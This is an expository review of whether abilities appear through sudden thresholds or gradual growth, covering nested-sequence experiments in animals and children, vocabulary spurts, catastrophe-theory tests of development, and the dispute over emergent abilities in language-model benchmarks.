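In the 2020 experiment, children with better working memory produced more nested orders. According to Carnegie Mellon University, the researchers also suggested that children and monkeys made more errors because they had less working memory. This fits the capacity theory, but older or more attentive children may do better at both tasks. The crows' choices became less consistent towards the end of a six-symbol sequence, which suggests a memory limit but doesn't show what would happen if they had more memory.

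The causal link could also run from language to memory. In *Modeling Coevolution between Language and Memory Capacity during Language Origin*, Gong and Shuai (2015) used a computer simulation in which individuals with small memories exchanged messages, and those who communicated well had more offspring. Memory capacity rose as a shared language developed and stopped rising once it was large enough for that language. The simulated memory was a long-term store of words and rules, so the result doesn't carry over directly to working memory. But it shows how two abilities could increase together without either having to cross a threshold first.

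### Rhythms within rhythms in wild orangutans

The bracket experiments all use human symbols and long training. De Gregorio, Gamba and Lameira (2025), in *Third‐order self‐embedded vocal motifs in wild orangutans*, looked for nesting in natural calls. In a Sumatran forest, an experimenter crawled under a sheet with a tiger pattern or one of three unnatural patterns. Seven wild female orangutans gave 14 alarm responses.

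The researchers grouped calls by the silence between them. Gaps of up to 0.2 seconds joined calls into a combination, gaps of up to 2 seconds joined combinations into a bout, and gaps of up to 20 seconds joined bouts into a series. At each level they compared neighbouring time intervals and found that nearly equal pairs were more common than slightly unequal pairs. They interpret this as regular beats nested at three levels, and therefore as recursion applied twice. An earlier study found two such levels in the long calls of male orangutans in Borneo.

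Part of this result comes from the grouping method, because restricting intervals to a fixed range limits how much neighbouring ones can differ. If intervals fell at random between 2 and 20 seconds, nearly equal pairs would be about 20% more common than slightly unequal ones, after allowing for the width of each category. The excess in the orangutan calls was larger, from about 40% to over 120%, so some of the regularity is probably real.

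Nested rhythm is much weaker evidence than a nested sentence. A church clock that strikes every quarter-hour, with a separate pattern every hour, produces one rhythm inside another without storing an unfinished item and completing it later. Nothing in the orangutan calls shows a dependency like the one between "mouse" and "died" in "the mouse the cat chased died".

De Gregorio and colleagues tentatively propose a threshold explanation, in which a brain whose networks are organised in nested layers may begin to produce nested calls once it is complex enough. They do not yet have a measure of neural complexity to compare with the calls.

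### A scaled-up primate brain

Brain anatomy makes a gradual increase plausible. Suzana Herculano-Houzel (2009) reported that a human brain has about 86 billion neurons, 16 billion of them in the cerebral cortex. That is about what one would expect for a primate brain of that size. She estimated that the other great apes have about 6 to 9 billion cortical neurons, so humans have roughly two to three times as many.

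Cantlon and Piantadosi attribute the increase to human embryos producing neurons for longer. They add that even the prefrontal cortex, which researchers once thought was special in humans, seems to have grown mainly in proportion to the rest of the brain. Their account also fits crows, since corvid brains have about the same density of neurons as primate brains, and corvids perform similarly to primates on many tasks.

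Their claim that more neurons lead to "exponential increases" in capacity is more doubtful. If each neuron could only be on or off, a group of N neurons would have 2ᴺ possible states, a number that grows exponentially with N. But Cantlon and Piantadosi define capacity as an amount of information, which grows with the logarithm of the number of states, so doubling the number of neurons would only double the capacity.

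Neuron count also can't be the whole explanation, since long-finned pilot whales have more than twice as many cortical neurons as humans. How the neurons connect and what the animal uses them for presumably matter more than the total. The finding that the human brain is an ordinary primate brain on a larger scale removes one objection to the capacity theory, that human anatomy should look new, but it doesn't show that the extra neurons raised memory past a threshold.

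### A new operation, a new kind of relation, or other people

Chomsky and Robert Berwick explain what sets humans apart with a single operation, Merge. It combines two items into an unordered set, so Merge(tea, cup) = {tea, cup}. It can also apply to its own output, as in {green, {tea, cup}}, which means a tea cup that is green, while {{green, tea}, cup} means a cup for green tea. Fujita and Fujita (2021), in *Human language evolution*, describe the view that Merge was the only new ingredient language needed, and that a simple mutation may have produced it.

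This would also be a sudden change in ability, but without a control variable, because Merge cannot be partly present and increase gradually. An animal without Merge should be unable to build one structure inside another, however much it can remember. If monkeys and crows really nest brackets, that is evidence against the strict version of this view. Its supporters can reply that ordering symbols on a screen differs from building phrases with meanings, or that the animals used association.

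Fujita and Fujita accept Merge but propose that it evolved gradually from the planning of actions. Putting a small cup into a medium one and then both into a large one requires treating the first pair as a unit. They say that only humans and a few intensively trained chimpanzees combine objects like this. Obvious factors, in their view, are better working memory and the ability to attend to several targets at once. On their account, a quantitative change could have helped to turn an older skill into a new operation, so the capacity theory and Merge could both be right. *The language faculty that wasn't* goes further and treats nesting as a skill people build, one construction at a time, from general sequence learning and experience of language.

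Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli (2008) instead think that only humans understand relations between relations, and that this ability supports abstract thought, causal reasoning and the understanding of other minds, as Haun (2025) summarises in *Uniquely Human Cognition*. For example, A is to A as B is to B because the items in each pair are the same. The sound pattern ABA also involves a relation, since its first and last items match. Watanabe and Tsuji suggest that experiments on patterned sequences may partly measure this understanding of relations.

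Studies of children suggest that failing a relational task doesn't necessarily mean lacking the ability it tests. Preschoolers tend to match pictures by the objects in them and ignore the relations between the objects. But research reviewed by Reindl and colleagues shows that four-year-olds can pass after practice on a simpler matching task, and that a story that gives the problem a causal context also helps. So some of the children's difficulty must be in seeing which feature matters. Animals may have the same difficulty, although that wouldn't explain why they need so much more training.

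Social learning is another possible explanation. Humans spend years with people who count, tell stories and give instructions, and Reindl and colleagues think this may be why the oldest children noticed order without a causal hint. Haun describes theories in which modest differences in cooperation or social learning make culture possible, and culture then produces the large differences in thinking. That would also be a threshold effect, but the control variable would be how well individuals learn from one another.

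Social learning may in turn depend on memory. In a puzzle-box experiment that Cantlon and Piantadosi cite, some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys learned one- or two-stage solutions from others, but only children aged three and four copied the three-stage solution. Kanzi's utterances were still short after years with humans and symbols, which suggests that a rich social environment isn't enough. It is difficult to separate the two explanations by comparing ordinary humans with ordinary apes, because humans have both more memory and more teaching.

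### An experiment that could separate them

A better test would change only the memory load. Researchers could train monkeys, crows, apes and children on one and two levels of nested brackets, without borders, and then show them three levels for the first time. In half the trials, the screen would display the symbols already chosen, in order, so the participant didn't have to remember them. The same participants would also learn crossed sequences of equal length. Ferrigno and Carey already use the contrast between nested and crossed patterns to study how people represent them, in *The representation of recursive center-embedded and cross-serial sequences in children and adults*.

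If limited memory holds animals back, the display should let some of them extend the nested pattern to a level they have never practised. If they lack an operation for nesting, the display should help them with crossed sequences but not with nested ones. Trouble with relations should affect both patterns, because both require matching each opening symbol with its partner. Researchers could test for social learning by comparing apes that grew up with symbols to apes that did not.

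Liao and colleagues avoided testing a deeper, untrained level because even children find it hard and because adding more pairs puts heavy demands on memory. The display would reduce those demands, though human adults can sometimes manage without it. In *Discovery of a Recursive Principle*, about 40% of participants trained on three levels of a simpler pattern, which requires only counting, correctly handled the first four-level sequence they saw.

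The capacity theory also predicts that adults will start to respond like children or untrained monkeys if they have to remember a list of digits while they order the brackets. Researchers could lengthen the list one digit at a time. A steady fall in nested orders would show only that the task needs memory. A switch from nested to crossed orders over one or two added digits would be much better evidence of a threshold, if it occurred within individuals and not just in the group average.

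## Vocabulary growth in young children

Psychologists have long reported that individual children suddenly start adding words faster early in vocabulary growth. Children say their first words between about 8 and 14 months and add only a few a month at first. Textbooks describe a jump to 10 or 20 new words a week at around 50 words, usually before the second birthday. This jump is called the vocabulary spurt, vocabulary explosion or naming explosion. An average child says about 300 words at 24 months.

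Most explanations involve a new development in the child's mind at about this time. The best known is a "naming insight", the realisation that all things have names. Some psychologists instead propose that the child starts to sort objects into categories, learns to pick out single words from running speech, or gets better at retrieving words from memory. Known words may also help the child learn new ones. A child who knows "cup" and hears "whisk" while looking at a cup and a whisk can guess that the new word means the other object.

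The usual way of looking for a spurt almost guarantees finding one. Goldfield and Reznick (1990) counted a spurt when a child learned ten new words in two and a half weeks, and found one in 13 of 18 children. Anyone who knows 60,000 words at 18, a common estimate, must have learned at least that fast at some point. A child who learns one word in the first week, two in the second, three in the third, and so on would meet the criterion by the sixth week, and would know 55 words after ten weeks and 300 after 24. A chart of the total would appear to rise suddenly, although the pace never increases by more than one word a week. A child could also meet the criterion briefly by learning many new words on a single outing, such as a trip to the zoo.

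### Two stages or a gradual rise

Ganger and Brent (2004), in *Reexamining the Vocabulary Spurt*, proposed a stricter test. They plotted each child's learning rate, in new words per day, against the number of words the child already knew. If there are two stages, the rate should stay low, rise quickly and then level off. The logistic function has this shape:

rate = a / (1 + e^(−b(x − c))).

Here x is the number of words known, a is the rate after the switch, b is the steepness of the switch, and c is the vocabulary size at which it happens. The alternative was a quadratic curve, which can bend upwards or downwards but has no inflection point, meaning no place where the rate rises faster than it does before or after. Both curves have three adjustable numbers, so neither can fit better just by having more of them. A child counted as having a spurt only if c fell between 20 and 90 words and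 the data were at least 100 times as probable under the logistic curve as under the quadratic.

The new data came from parents of twins, who listed every word each twin said each day. Ganger and Brent used only one twin from any pair. They also read the numbers off Goldfield and Reznick's published graphs and reanalysed a record of a girl called Keren that her mother had published in 1987.

| Records | Children | Clear spurt | Borderline |
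|---|---|---|---|
| Twins | 20 | 4 | 1 |
| Goldfield and Reznick's children | 17 | 1 | 1 |
| Keren | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 38 | 5 | 2 |

Counting only nouns didn't help to find vocabulary spurts, as only one of 11 children had a clear one. Following children until they knew 150 words didn't help either. Three of 18 had a spurt, and none of these spurts came later than a vocabulary of 91 words.

The test treats gradual growth as the default, so a child whose record fits both curves equally well counts as having no spurt. This matters most for Goldfield and Reznick's children, whose graphs have only one point every two and a half weeks. For seven of the 17, both curves explained at least 95% of the variation, and only one of these seven counted as having a spurt. Some of the other six may have had two stages of growth, but the data were too sparse to show them. Still, the result removes the main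 support for the naming insight, which psychologists had proposed to explain a spurt they believed nearly every child had.

Smooth curves also fit much larger samples. Moore and ten Bosch (2009), in *Modelling Vocabulary Growth from Birth to Young Adulthood*, fitted a single growth curve to checklist data from 1,789 American children and saw no need for a separate spurt. When they extended the curve to an assumed adult vocabulary of 40,000 words, growth was fastest at about age five, at 700 words a month. But the checklist data give only the share of children at each age who know each word. Even if each child's vocabulary growth sped up suddenly, the average would rise smoothly if the children sped up at different times.

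### Acceleration without a change in the learner

Children learn words faster as they get older, though for most the rate rises gradually. Ganger and Brent suggest that the speedup comes from many small improvements in a child's abilities. McMurray (2007), in *Defusing the Childhood Vocabulary Explosion*, showed that learning can speed up even if the child's abilities don't improve.

In McMurray's simulation, a learner works on 10,000 words at once. Each word gains one point per time step, and the learner knows a word once it has enough points to reach its threshold. The thresholds follow a bell curve centred on 4,000 points, so a few words are easy and many more are moderately difficult. Every word gains points at a steady rate, but the number of words learned in each period keeps growing until the learner knows half of them.

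As a smaller example with invented numbers, suppose a child learns 2,000 words at ages that average 30 months, with a standard deviation of 6 months.

| Age in months | Words known | New words in the past three months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | |
| 15 | 12 | 9 |
| 18 | 46 | 34 |
| 21 | 134 | 88 |
| 24 | 317 | 183 |
| 27 | 617 | 300 |
| 30 | 1,000 | 383 |

A child learns words gradually, even though their vocabulary seems to grow suddenly after it reaches nearly 50 words at 18 months. A word that takes 24 months to learn is half learned at 12 months and three-quarters learned at 18 months, before the child has ever said it.

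This child would fail Ganger and Brent's test because the learning rate, plotted against vocabulary size, climbs fastest at the start and has no inflection point. For each word added to the vocabulary, the rate rises by about 0.37 words a month between 12 and 46 words, 0.29 between 46 and 134, and 0.20 between 134 and 317. McMurray's model with a bell curve therefore fits the children who speed up gradually, but the five with a clear switch need another explanation, such as a gap between a group of easy words and the rest.

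McMurray also let each learned word make the remaining words easier to learn, and vocabulary growth accelerated more. But growth accelerated even when each learned word made the others harder. Accelerating growth is therefore no evidence that early words help children learn later ones.

McMurray goes too far in calling acceleration an "unavoidable by-product of variation in difficulty", because there must also be fewer easy words than harder ones, as he says elsewhere in the paper. If the 2,000 words were spread evenly between 12 and 52 months, the child would learn 50 a month throughout, even though the words varied a great deal in difficulty. McMurray gives two reasons to expect fewer easy words. First, the difficulty of a word depends on many things, such as its sound, its grammar and how often children hear it, and a sum of many independent influences tends towards a bell curve. Second,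 when he ran the simulation with difficulties based on the frequencies of the 2,000 most common English words, growth accelerated again.

The second reason depends on how frequency translates into difficulty. If word frequencies followed Zipf's law and a child had to hear every word the same number of times, the hundredth most common word would take 100 times as long to learn as the most common, and vocabulary would grow at a constant rate. McMurray based difficulty on the logarithm of frequency. This shrinks the differences in difficulty between rare words, so a child can learn many of them at about the same time, and under Zipf's law vocabulary then grows exponentially. The model proves that an explosion needs no special mechanism, but researchers would need measurements from children to know whether real words have the right spread of difficulty.

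### A word network that joins up abruptly

A steady rise in the number of words a child knows could still cause a sudden change in another ability. Ganger and Brent give the example of a child whose only word beginning with m is "mommy", and who can say "muh" and be understood. Once the child also wants to say "milk" and "more", "muh" becomes ambiguous, and the child has to store the sounds of all three words more precisely.

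Stella, Beckage and colleagues (2018), in *Multiplex model of mental lexicon reveals explosive learning in humans*, looked for a sudden change in the way words connect. Their network contains 8,531 English words and four layers of links. The first layer links two words if one brings the other to mind, as "house" does "bed". The other layers link synonyms, words where one names a type of the other, and words that sound alike. They looked for the largest "viable" cluster, in which each layer's links alone are enough to get from any word to any other without leaving the cluster. In the full network, this cluster has 1,173 words.

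To simulate a child's vocabulary growth, the researchers added words one at a time in order of the age at which people typically learn them. These ages came from a large online survey, in which estimates for "aim", for example, averaged 6.7 years with a standard deviation of 2.1 years. To allow for these differences, the researchers drew each word's age at random around its average and repeated the simulation 200 times. The viable cluster appeared at 7.7 years, give or take 0.6, when the network had about 2,500 words. In every run, adding a single word created a cluster of at least 260 words, with an average of 420.

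A five-word example shows how adding one word can make a viable cluster appear all at once. Suppose meaning links a to b and c to d, while sound links a to c and b to d. Using both kinds of link, you can get from any of these words to any other, but each layer on its own has only two separate pairs. Now add a word x with both kinds of link to b and c. The meaning layer becomes the chain a–b–x–c–d, and the sound layer becomes a–c–x–b–d. The ordinary cluster grows from four words to five, while the viable cluster grows from zero to five.

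The same happens in large random networks. With four independent layers, the right-hand side of the giant-cluster equation is raised to the fourth power, and its largest solution jumps from 0 to 0.67 when words reach an average of 3.5 links per layer. This is a true discontinuity, unlike the transition in ordinary percolation. A later review, *Cognitive modelling of concepts in the mental lexicon with multilayer networks* by Stella, Citraro and colleagues (2024), points out that in the English network, too, the ordinary cluster grew smoothly while the viable one jumped. No viable cluster formed without the sound layer.

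Stella and colleagues say that null models, simulations with some feature of the real data removed, do not reproduce the transition. Random word order did not reproduce it, but several other orders also produced large jumps.

| Order of learning | Age at the jump | Average jump |
|---|---|---|
| Typical age of learning | 7.7 | 420 words |
| Random | almost four years later | 30 words |
| Words with most links first | 5.8 | 430 words |
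| Words with most meanings first | 6.6 | 470 words |
| Shortest words first | 6.6 | 330 words |

When the most common words came first, the jump averaged 280 words and a second one followed at about age ten. So almost any sensible order makes this network join up abruptly, and the children's order mainly affects when the jump happens and how large it is. But the jump does require a word's links on different layers to be correlated. When the researchers shuffled the words separately on each layer, keeping the pattern of links, no viable cluster formed.

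No child took part in this research. The links come from dictionaries and adults' associations, so a simulated six-year-old who learns "character" and "nature" immediately connects them as an adult would. Stella and colleagues acknowledge that children may connect words differently, and show that the cluster survives when a few links change at random. But children's links may differ from adults' systematically.

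The age of 7.7 is also uncertain. In the simulation, a child of five and a half knows 1,000 words, whereas Moore and ten Bosch, using earlier estimates, assume that a real five-year-old knows about 14,000. The age therefore marks a position in a ranking of selected words, and a real child may reach the corresponding point much earlier. This weakens the researchers' comparison with other changes around age seven, such as faster reading and better reasoning by analogy.

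Being in the cluster may affect how quickly people recognise a word. Adults recognise words in the cluster in 552 milliseconds and other words in 600, although the gap shrinks to 13 milliseconds when the words compared have the same number of links. Nobody has shown that a child's speech or understanding changes when the cluster forms. To find out, researchers would have to track the same children's vocabularies and word associations for several years and test their language regularly.

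### Tests from catastrophe theory

Such a study would also need a way to tell a sudden change in behaviour from a fast but continuous one. In 1992 Han van der Maas and Peter Molenaar proposed taking the tests from catastrophe theory, the mathematics of how smooth changes in causes can produce jumps. They explain the method in *Catastrophe analysis of discontinuous development* (van der Maas and Molenaar, 1995). Its central equation is

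X³ − aX − b = 0,

where X is the behaviour and a and b are two control variables. If a is 0, X is the cube root of b, which rises steeply around zero but never jumps. If a is 3, there are two stable states whenever b is between −2 and 2. Suppose b starts well below this range and slowly rises. X stays low until b reaches 2, then jumps from −1 to 2. When b falls again, X stays high until b reaches −2, then jumps from 1 to −2.

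Researchers can look for several signs of such a transition. Scores should form two clusters with few or none in between, and individuals should jump from one cluster to the other. The jump up should also happen at a different point from the jump back, a pattern called hysteresis. Van der Maas and Molenaar list eight signs, including unusually erratic behaviour near a transition.

They warn that fast continuous growth can also produce two clusters and a jump. Suppose a test has six equally hard questions, and children's odds of getting each one right are spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, from 1:150 to 150:1. About 28% of the children will get every question wrong, 28% will get every question right, and only 7% will get exactly three right, so the scores form two clusters even though the children's abilities are evenly spread.

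Van der Maas and Molenaar applied the tests to conservation, the understanding that pouring water into a narrower glass doesn't change its amount. Younger children usually say the glass with the higher water level has more. In one study, 101 children took a computer test 11 times over seven months. Of the 31 who used both the childish and the correct strategy during that time, 24 improved sharply between two sessions, within three weeks. One child changed during a pause of about 30 seconds within a session. The researchers concede that performance could have risen continuously between most of these sessions.

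Van der Maas and Molenaar looked for hysteresis by rolling a ball of clay into a longer and longer sausage and then shortening it again. One child thought a matching ball was heavier than the sausage at 10 and 20 centimetres, but thought the sausage was heavier at 40 and 80. As the sausage got shorter, the child still called it heavier at 20 centimetres and changed back only at 10, so the answer at 20 centimetres depended on whether the sausage had been longer or shorter before. But only a few of the 65 children responded like this, and the researchers call the results inconclusive.

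### The balance scale

The best-known application is *Evidence for the Phase transition from rule I to rule II* (Jansen and van der Maas, 2001). Children see a scale with weights on pegs and predict which side will go down. Younger children tend to compare only the number of weights, which psychologists call Rule I. Under Rule II, a child also considers the weights' distance from the centre, but only when both sides have the same number of weights. Jansen and van der Maas tested 314 children aged 6 to 10, and then another 302 with an adapted test. They found four of the five signs they looked for and concluded that the change from Rule I to Rule II is discontinuous.

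Schapiro and McClelland (2009), in *A connectionist model of a continuous developmental transition in the balance scale task*, examined the first experiment in more detail. On a pretest, 52% of the children had the score expected from Rule I and 24% the score expected from Rule II, but 13% scored in between, where no scores were expected. To look for hysteresis, Jansen and van der Maas had shown scales with equal weights and gradually increased, then reduced, the difference between the weights' distances from the fulcrum.

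Schapiro and McClelland gave nearly the same questions to a small neural network that learned gradually and stored no rules. After each answer in the test, the network adjusted its attention to weight and distance in whatever direction made that answer more definite. The researchers also added random noise.

| Answers as the difference in distance rose and fell | Children | Network |
|---|---|---|
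| Wrong throughout | 31.8% | 29.5% |
| Right throughout | 32.5% | 51.0% |
| Switched to right and stayed there | 8.3% | 5.2% |
| Switched back at a smaller difference (hysteresis) | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| Switched back at the same difference | 3.5% | 5.5% |

The network showed the same four signs as the children, including hysteresis, which Jansen and van der Maas had treated as sufficient proof of a discontinuity. The evidence for hysteresis in children comes from seven cases out of 314. Thirteen of the 26 sudden jumps were also very small, because those children got only the first and hardest question wrong.

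The network doesn't account for how often children change abruptly. Between the pretest and a second test soon afterwards, 20 of 298 children went straight from the Rule I score to the Rule II score. The network did this in 7 of 1,680 test sessions. Schapiro and McClelland accept that some children may change abruptly, perhaps by adopting an explicit rule, but think most change gradually.

### What a growth curve cannot show

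A growth curve gives one level of performance for each moment, so a steep enough continuous curve can look like any jump if the measurements are far enough apart. Measuring more often shortens the gaps between measurements but never eliminates them. Testing for hysteresis avoids this problem because it compares answers to the same question under the same conditions, reached once from below and once from above. If performance depended only on those conditions, the two answers would match, however steep the curve.

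This comparison can mislead, as Schapiro and McClelland's network shows. Earlier answers still affected the network's attention on the way down, so its internal conditions were not the same as on the way up. Children may also carry over an answer from one question to the next. If hysteresis disappeared when researchers left a day between questions, it would probably be a short-lived effect of this kind.

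Researchers could test whether word learning speeds up abruptly by looking for two clusters of children, one learning slowly and one learning quickly. The five clear spurts that Ganger and Brent found came at vocabularies of 26, 29, 33, 44 and 56 words. If many children have such a spurt, a large group who all know 40 words should contain slow learners who haven't reached theirs and fast learners who have, with few in between. Researchers would have to measure each child's pace over several weeks, so that they don't mistake a brief burst of new words, such as after a trip to the zoo, for a lasting change. They would also have to check that individual children move from the slow group to the fast one, since some children may learn faster simply because they hear more speech at home. They can't test whether learning slows down again at a different point, because that would require shrinking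 a child's vocabulary.

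## Language-model benchmarks: sudden jumps or artifacts of the score

AI developers often train several versions of the same language model that differ mainly in size. Researchers can give every version the same questions and score the answers in more than one way. The dispute over "emergent abilities" is mostly about how the choice of scoring method changes the curve of performance against model size.

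### The 2022 claim

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, gathered published test results from several families of models. They counted an ability as emergent if small models did about as well as random guessing and larger ones did much better, so that extending the small models' curve would not have predicted the success. Most of the tests used few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains a few solved examples before the question and the model's parameters stay fixed.

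They measured scale mainly by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. This is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens.

| Task | Smallest version above chance | Parameters | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction, two-digit multiplication | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2 × 10²² |
| The same | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1 × 10²³ |
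| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3 × 10²³ |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects) | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, 30 of the subjects | Chinchilla | 70 billion | 5 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, 26 of the subjects | Gopher | 280 billion | 5 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context (does a word mean the same in two sentences?) | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

These are the sizes of the first models that succeeded, and the thresholds could be much lower. Gopher came in versions with 0.4, 1.4, 7.1 and 280 billion parameters, so its MMLU score could have risen above chance anywhere between 7.1 and 280 billion, a fortyfold range. The range is tenfold for Chinchilla and thirteenfold for GPT-3.

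A flat performance curve can mislead researchers about what larger models will be able to do. On the Word in Context benchmark, GPT-3 did no better than chance even at its largest size, and its developers suspected that the model's basic design was at fault. PaLM later succeeded with much the same design and about eight times the compute.

### How BIG-bench measured a breakthrough

Many of the examples came from BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks that 450 researchers contributed. *Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024), by one of those contributors, summarises the main pattern: tasks that depend on knowledge or memorisation improved gradually, while tasks with several steps or a brittle score showed breakthroughs. It adds that even the best models were far behind people.

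The BIG-bench team defined a measure of this, called breakthroughness. It divides the difference between a model family's highest and lowest scores by the median step in score from one model size to the next. The result is negative if the lowest score belongs to a larger model than the highest. If five models score 5, 17.5, 30, 42.5 and 55%, the range is 50 points and every step is 12.5, so breakthroughness is 4. If they score 5, 5.1, 5, 5.1 and 55%, it is 500. The measure depends heavily on how noisy the low scores are. If the small models' scores vary by two points instead of a tenth of a point, it drops to 25, although the final jump is almost as large.

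Wei and colleagues sorted the tasks by hand instead. Of the 210 tasks in their version, they listed 58 as improving smoothly, 67 as emergent and 45 as flat, meaning no model beat chance. The other 40 fitted none of these groups. Wei and colleagues found no clear trend in which kinds of task were emergent, and arithmetic had relatively few emergent tasks. The labels involve some judgement. BIG-bench gave naming chemical elements from their atomic numbers as an example of high breakthroughness, but Wei and colleagues put it on the smooth list.

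### How small errors compound

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), set out to explain the jumps without any sudden change in the models. Suppose that the loss per token falls smoothly as a power of the number of parameters N:

loss = (N/c)^α,

where c is a constant and α is negative. Since loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct token, that probability is p = exp(−loss). If an answer has L tokens and errors are independent, the chance that all of them are right is p^L. The expected number of wrong tokens is L × (1 − p).

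| Chance that each token is right | Five-token answers fully right | Wrong tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 33% | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 95% | 0.05 |

When only fully correct answers count, a model that gets half its tokens right looks almost unable to do the task, but counting its wrong tokens shows that it has made substantial progress.

Exact match equals exp(−L × loss), so quadrupling the answer's length has the same effect as quadrupling the loss. The numbers in the next table are invented, and the loss halves each time the model becomes ten times larger.

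| Parameters | One-token answers right | Four-token answers right | Wrong tokens in a four-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 6% | 0.002% | 3.8 |
| 100 million | 25% | 0.4% | 3.0 |
| 1 billion | 50% | 6% | 2.0 |
| 10 billion | 71% | 25% | 1.2 |
| 100 billion | 84% | 50% | 0.6 |

A model must be 100 times larger to reach a given score on four-token answers than to reach the same score on one-token answers. On a logarithmic axis, a longer answer therefore shifts the rise to larger models without making it steeper. The rise looks more like a jump because more of the tested models fall on the flat part of the curve.

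GPT-3 models with 6.7, 13 and 175 billion parameters scored 1%, 8% and 80% on three-digit addition. The negative logarithms of these scores, which equal L × loss in the formula, are 4.6, 2.5 and 0.22. As a rough check, a power law through the first two values predicts a score of 79% for the largest model. Because the 1% is rounded, the prediction could be anywhere between about 71% and 87%, but the jump from 8% to 80% clearly doesn't require a break in the underlying error.

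For the formula to fit, the error per token on these sums must fall about elevenfold between 13 and 175 billion parameters. A model's overall loss falls far less over the same range. So the formula explains the shape of the accuracy curve, but not why the models improved so much faster at addition than at predicting text in general. Wei and colleagues made a similar point in 2022 when they argued that all-or-nothing scoring of the final answer can't explain why the intermediate steps become better than chance.

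### Three tests of the objection

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested the idea on four versions of GPT-3, with 0.35, 1.3, 6.7 and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. Under exact match, performance jumped when the answer had four or five digits. But the improvement looked smooth when the researchers scored the same outputs by token edit distance, which is the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer.

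They also generated more test questions, because a model that gets one sum in a thousand right will score zero on a 100-question test about 90% of the time. On the larger tests, every model did better than chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer, as the formula predicts.

This is good evidence that the small models had some ability to do the task. It is weaker evidence that performance improves smoothly with size, because there is still no model between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, also object that the second chart has a logarithmic vertical axis, on which a rise from 10% to 100% looks no bigger than one from 0.1% to 1%.

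The second test covered BIG-bench as a whole. If the jumps came from the models, they should appear under any reasonable score. Of the 39 scores used, at most five showed possible jumps. Using the hand-made labels from 2022, Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities appeared under two scores, exact match and multiple-choice grade. Multiple-choice grade gives credit only if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option. The percentage would be more informative alongside the share of all BIG-bench tasks scored in these two ways, since many jumps will appear under commonly used scores whatever the cause.

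"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also argues that a search across so many combinations of task, score and model family will turn up some jumps by chance. It lists about 220 tasks, 40 scores per task and 10 model families. The paper puts the total at about a million combinations, but these figures multiply to about 88,000, which is still enough for the argument to hold.

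"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" rescored the LaMDA models' public outputs with the Brier score instead of multiple-choice grade, and the jumps disappeared. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the probability the model gives each option and the correct value (1 for the right answer, 0 for the others), so lower is better.

In the third test, the researchers deliberately created jumps in image networks, where nobody had reported any. One set of small networks compressed photographs and reconstructed them, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers counted only reconstructions whose error was below a fixed cutoff, the networks seemed to acquire the ability to reconstruct images suddenly. Networks that classified handwritten characters also seemed to improve suddenly when the researchers gave credit only for classifying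 several images in a row correctly.

So a harsh score is enough to produce a jump, but that doesn't prove that harsh scores produced all the jumps in language models. Schaeffer and colleagues write that their paper should not be read as claiming that these models cannot have emergent abilities. Schaeffer was blunter in an interview with Stanford HAI, where he said the mirage exists only because of the programmers' choice of metric.

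### What a graded score leaves out

Anyone designing a graded score has to decide which wrong answers are nearly right. If the correct answer is 21, edit distance rates 11 and 22 as equally close because each has one wrong digit, although 11 is off by 10 and 22 is off by 1. Berti and colleagues give the sum 4,237 + 5,487 = 9,724. An answer of 2,724 has only one wrong digit but is off by 7,000.

Scoring an answer by how far it is from the correct number isn't obviously better. A pupil who forgets to carry a one into the thousands column is off by 1,000 but may understand almost everything about addition.

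The more serious worry is that a model can earn partial credit without getting closer to the ability. The last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so a model can get it right by memorising 100 pairs, without learning to carry. A smooth rise in partial credit shows that something improved before the jump, but researchers still have to show that it was a step towards the ability.

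Some scores that give partial credit are also less gradual than they seem. Wei and colleagues found that the jumps on three BIG-bench tasks remained under scores such as BLEU, which counts the words and short phrases that an answer shares with a reference answer. But Schaeffer and colleagues point out that BLEU combines the matches for runs of one, two, three and four words so that a zero for any of them makes the total zero. A three-word answer therefore scores zero even if it is identical to the correct one. BLEU can thus create a jump itself, which weakens Berti and colleagues' argument from a sudden gain in French-to-English translation, also measured with BLEU.

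Loss avoids this problem. On all six BIG-bench tasks that Wei and colleagues checked, the loss on the correct answers was already falling while accuracy was still at chance. This supports the idea of hidden progress. However, when models transcribe the International Phonetic Alphabet into English spelling, the loss itself has a large kink, which Wei emphasises in his later reply. He also notes that no one had been able to predict from the smooth part of the curve when accuracy would start to rise sharply.

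### A tipping point in the loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by loss instead of size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, saved copies about every 43 billion tokens, and gave the copies 12 tests. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size.

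On eight of the tests, scores improved steadily from the start. On MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and school mathematics problems in both languages, all three models stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then their scores climbed. Twenty-eight smaller models, trained on at most 500 billion tokens, never got above chance on these four tests.

Scores on RACE, a reading test with the same multiple-choice format as MMLU, improved smoothly, so the format can't explain the jump on MMLU. Du and colleagues suspect the difference arises because MMLU is harder, since it requires outside knowledge while RACE supplies the passage that contains the answer.

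They then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics. The probability of the correct option stayed at chance until the loss fell to the same point. The Brier score improved earlier, but they argue that this early gain doesn't reflect knowledge, since two models that ignore the question can still get different Brier scores.

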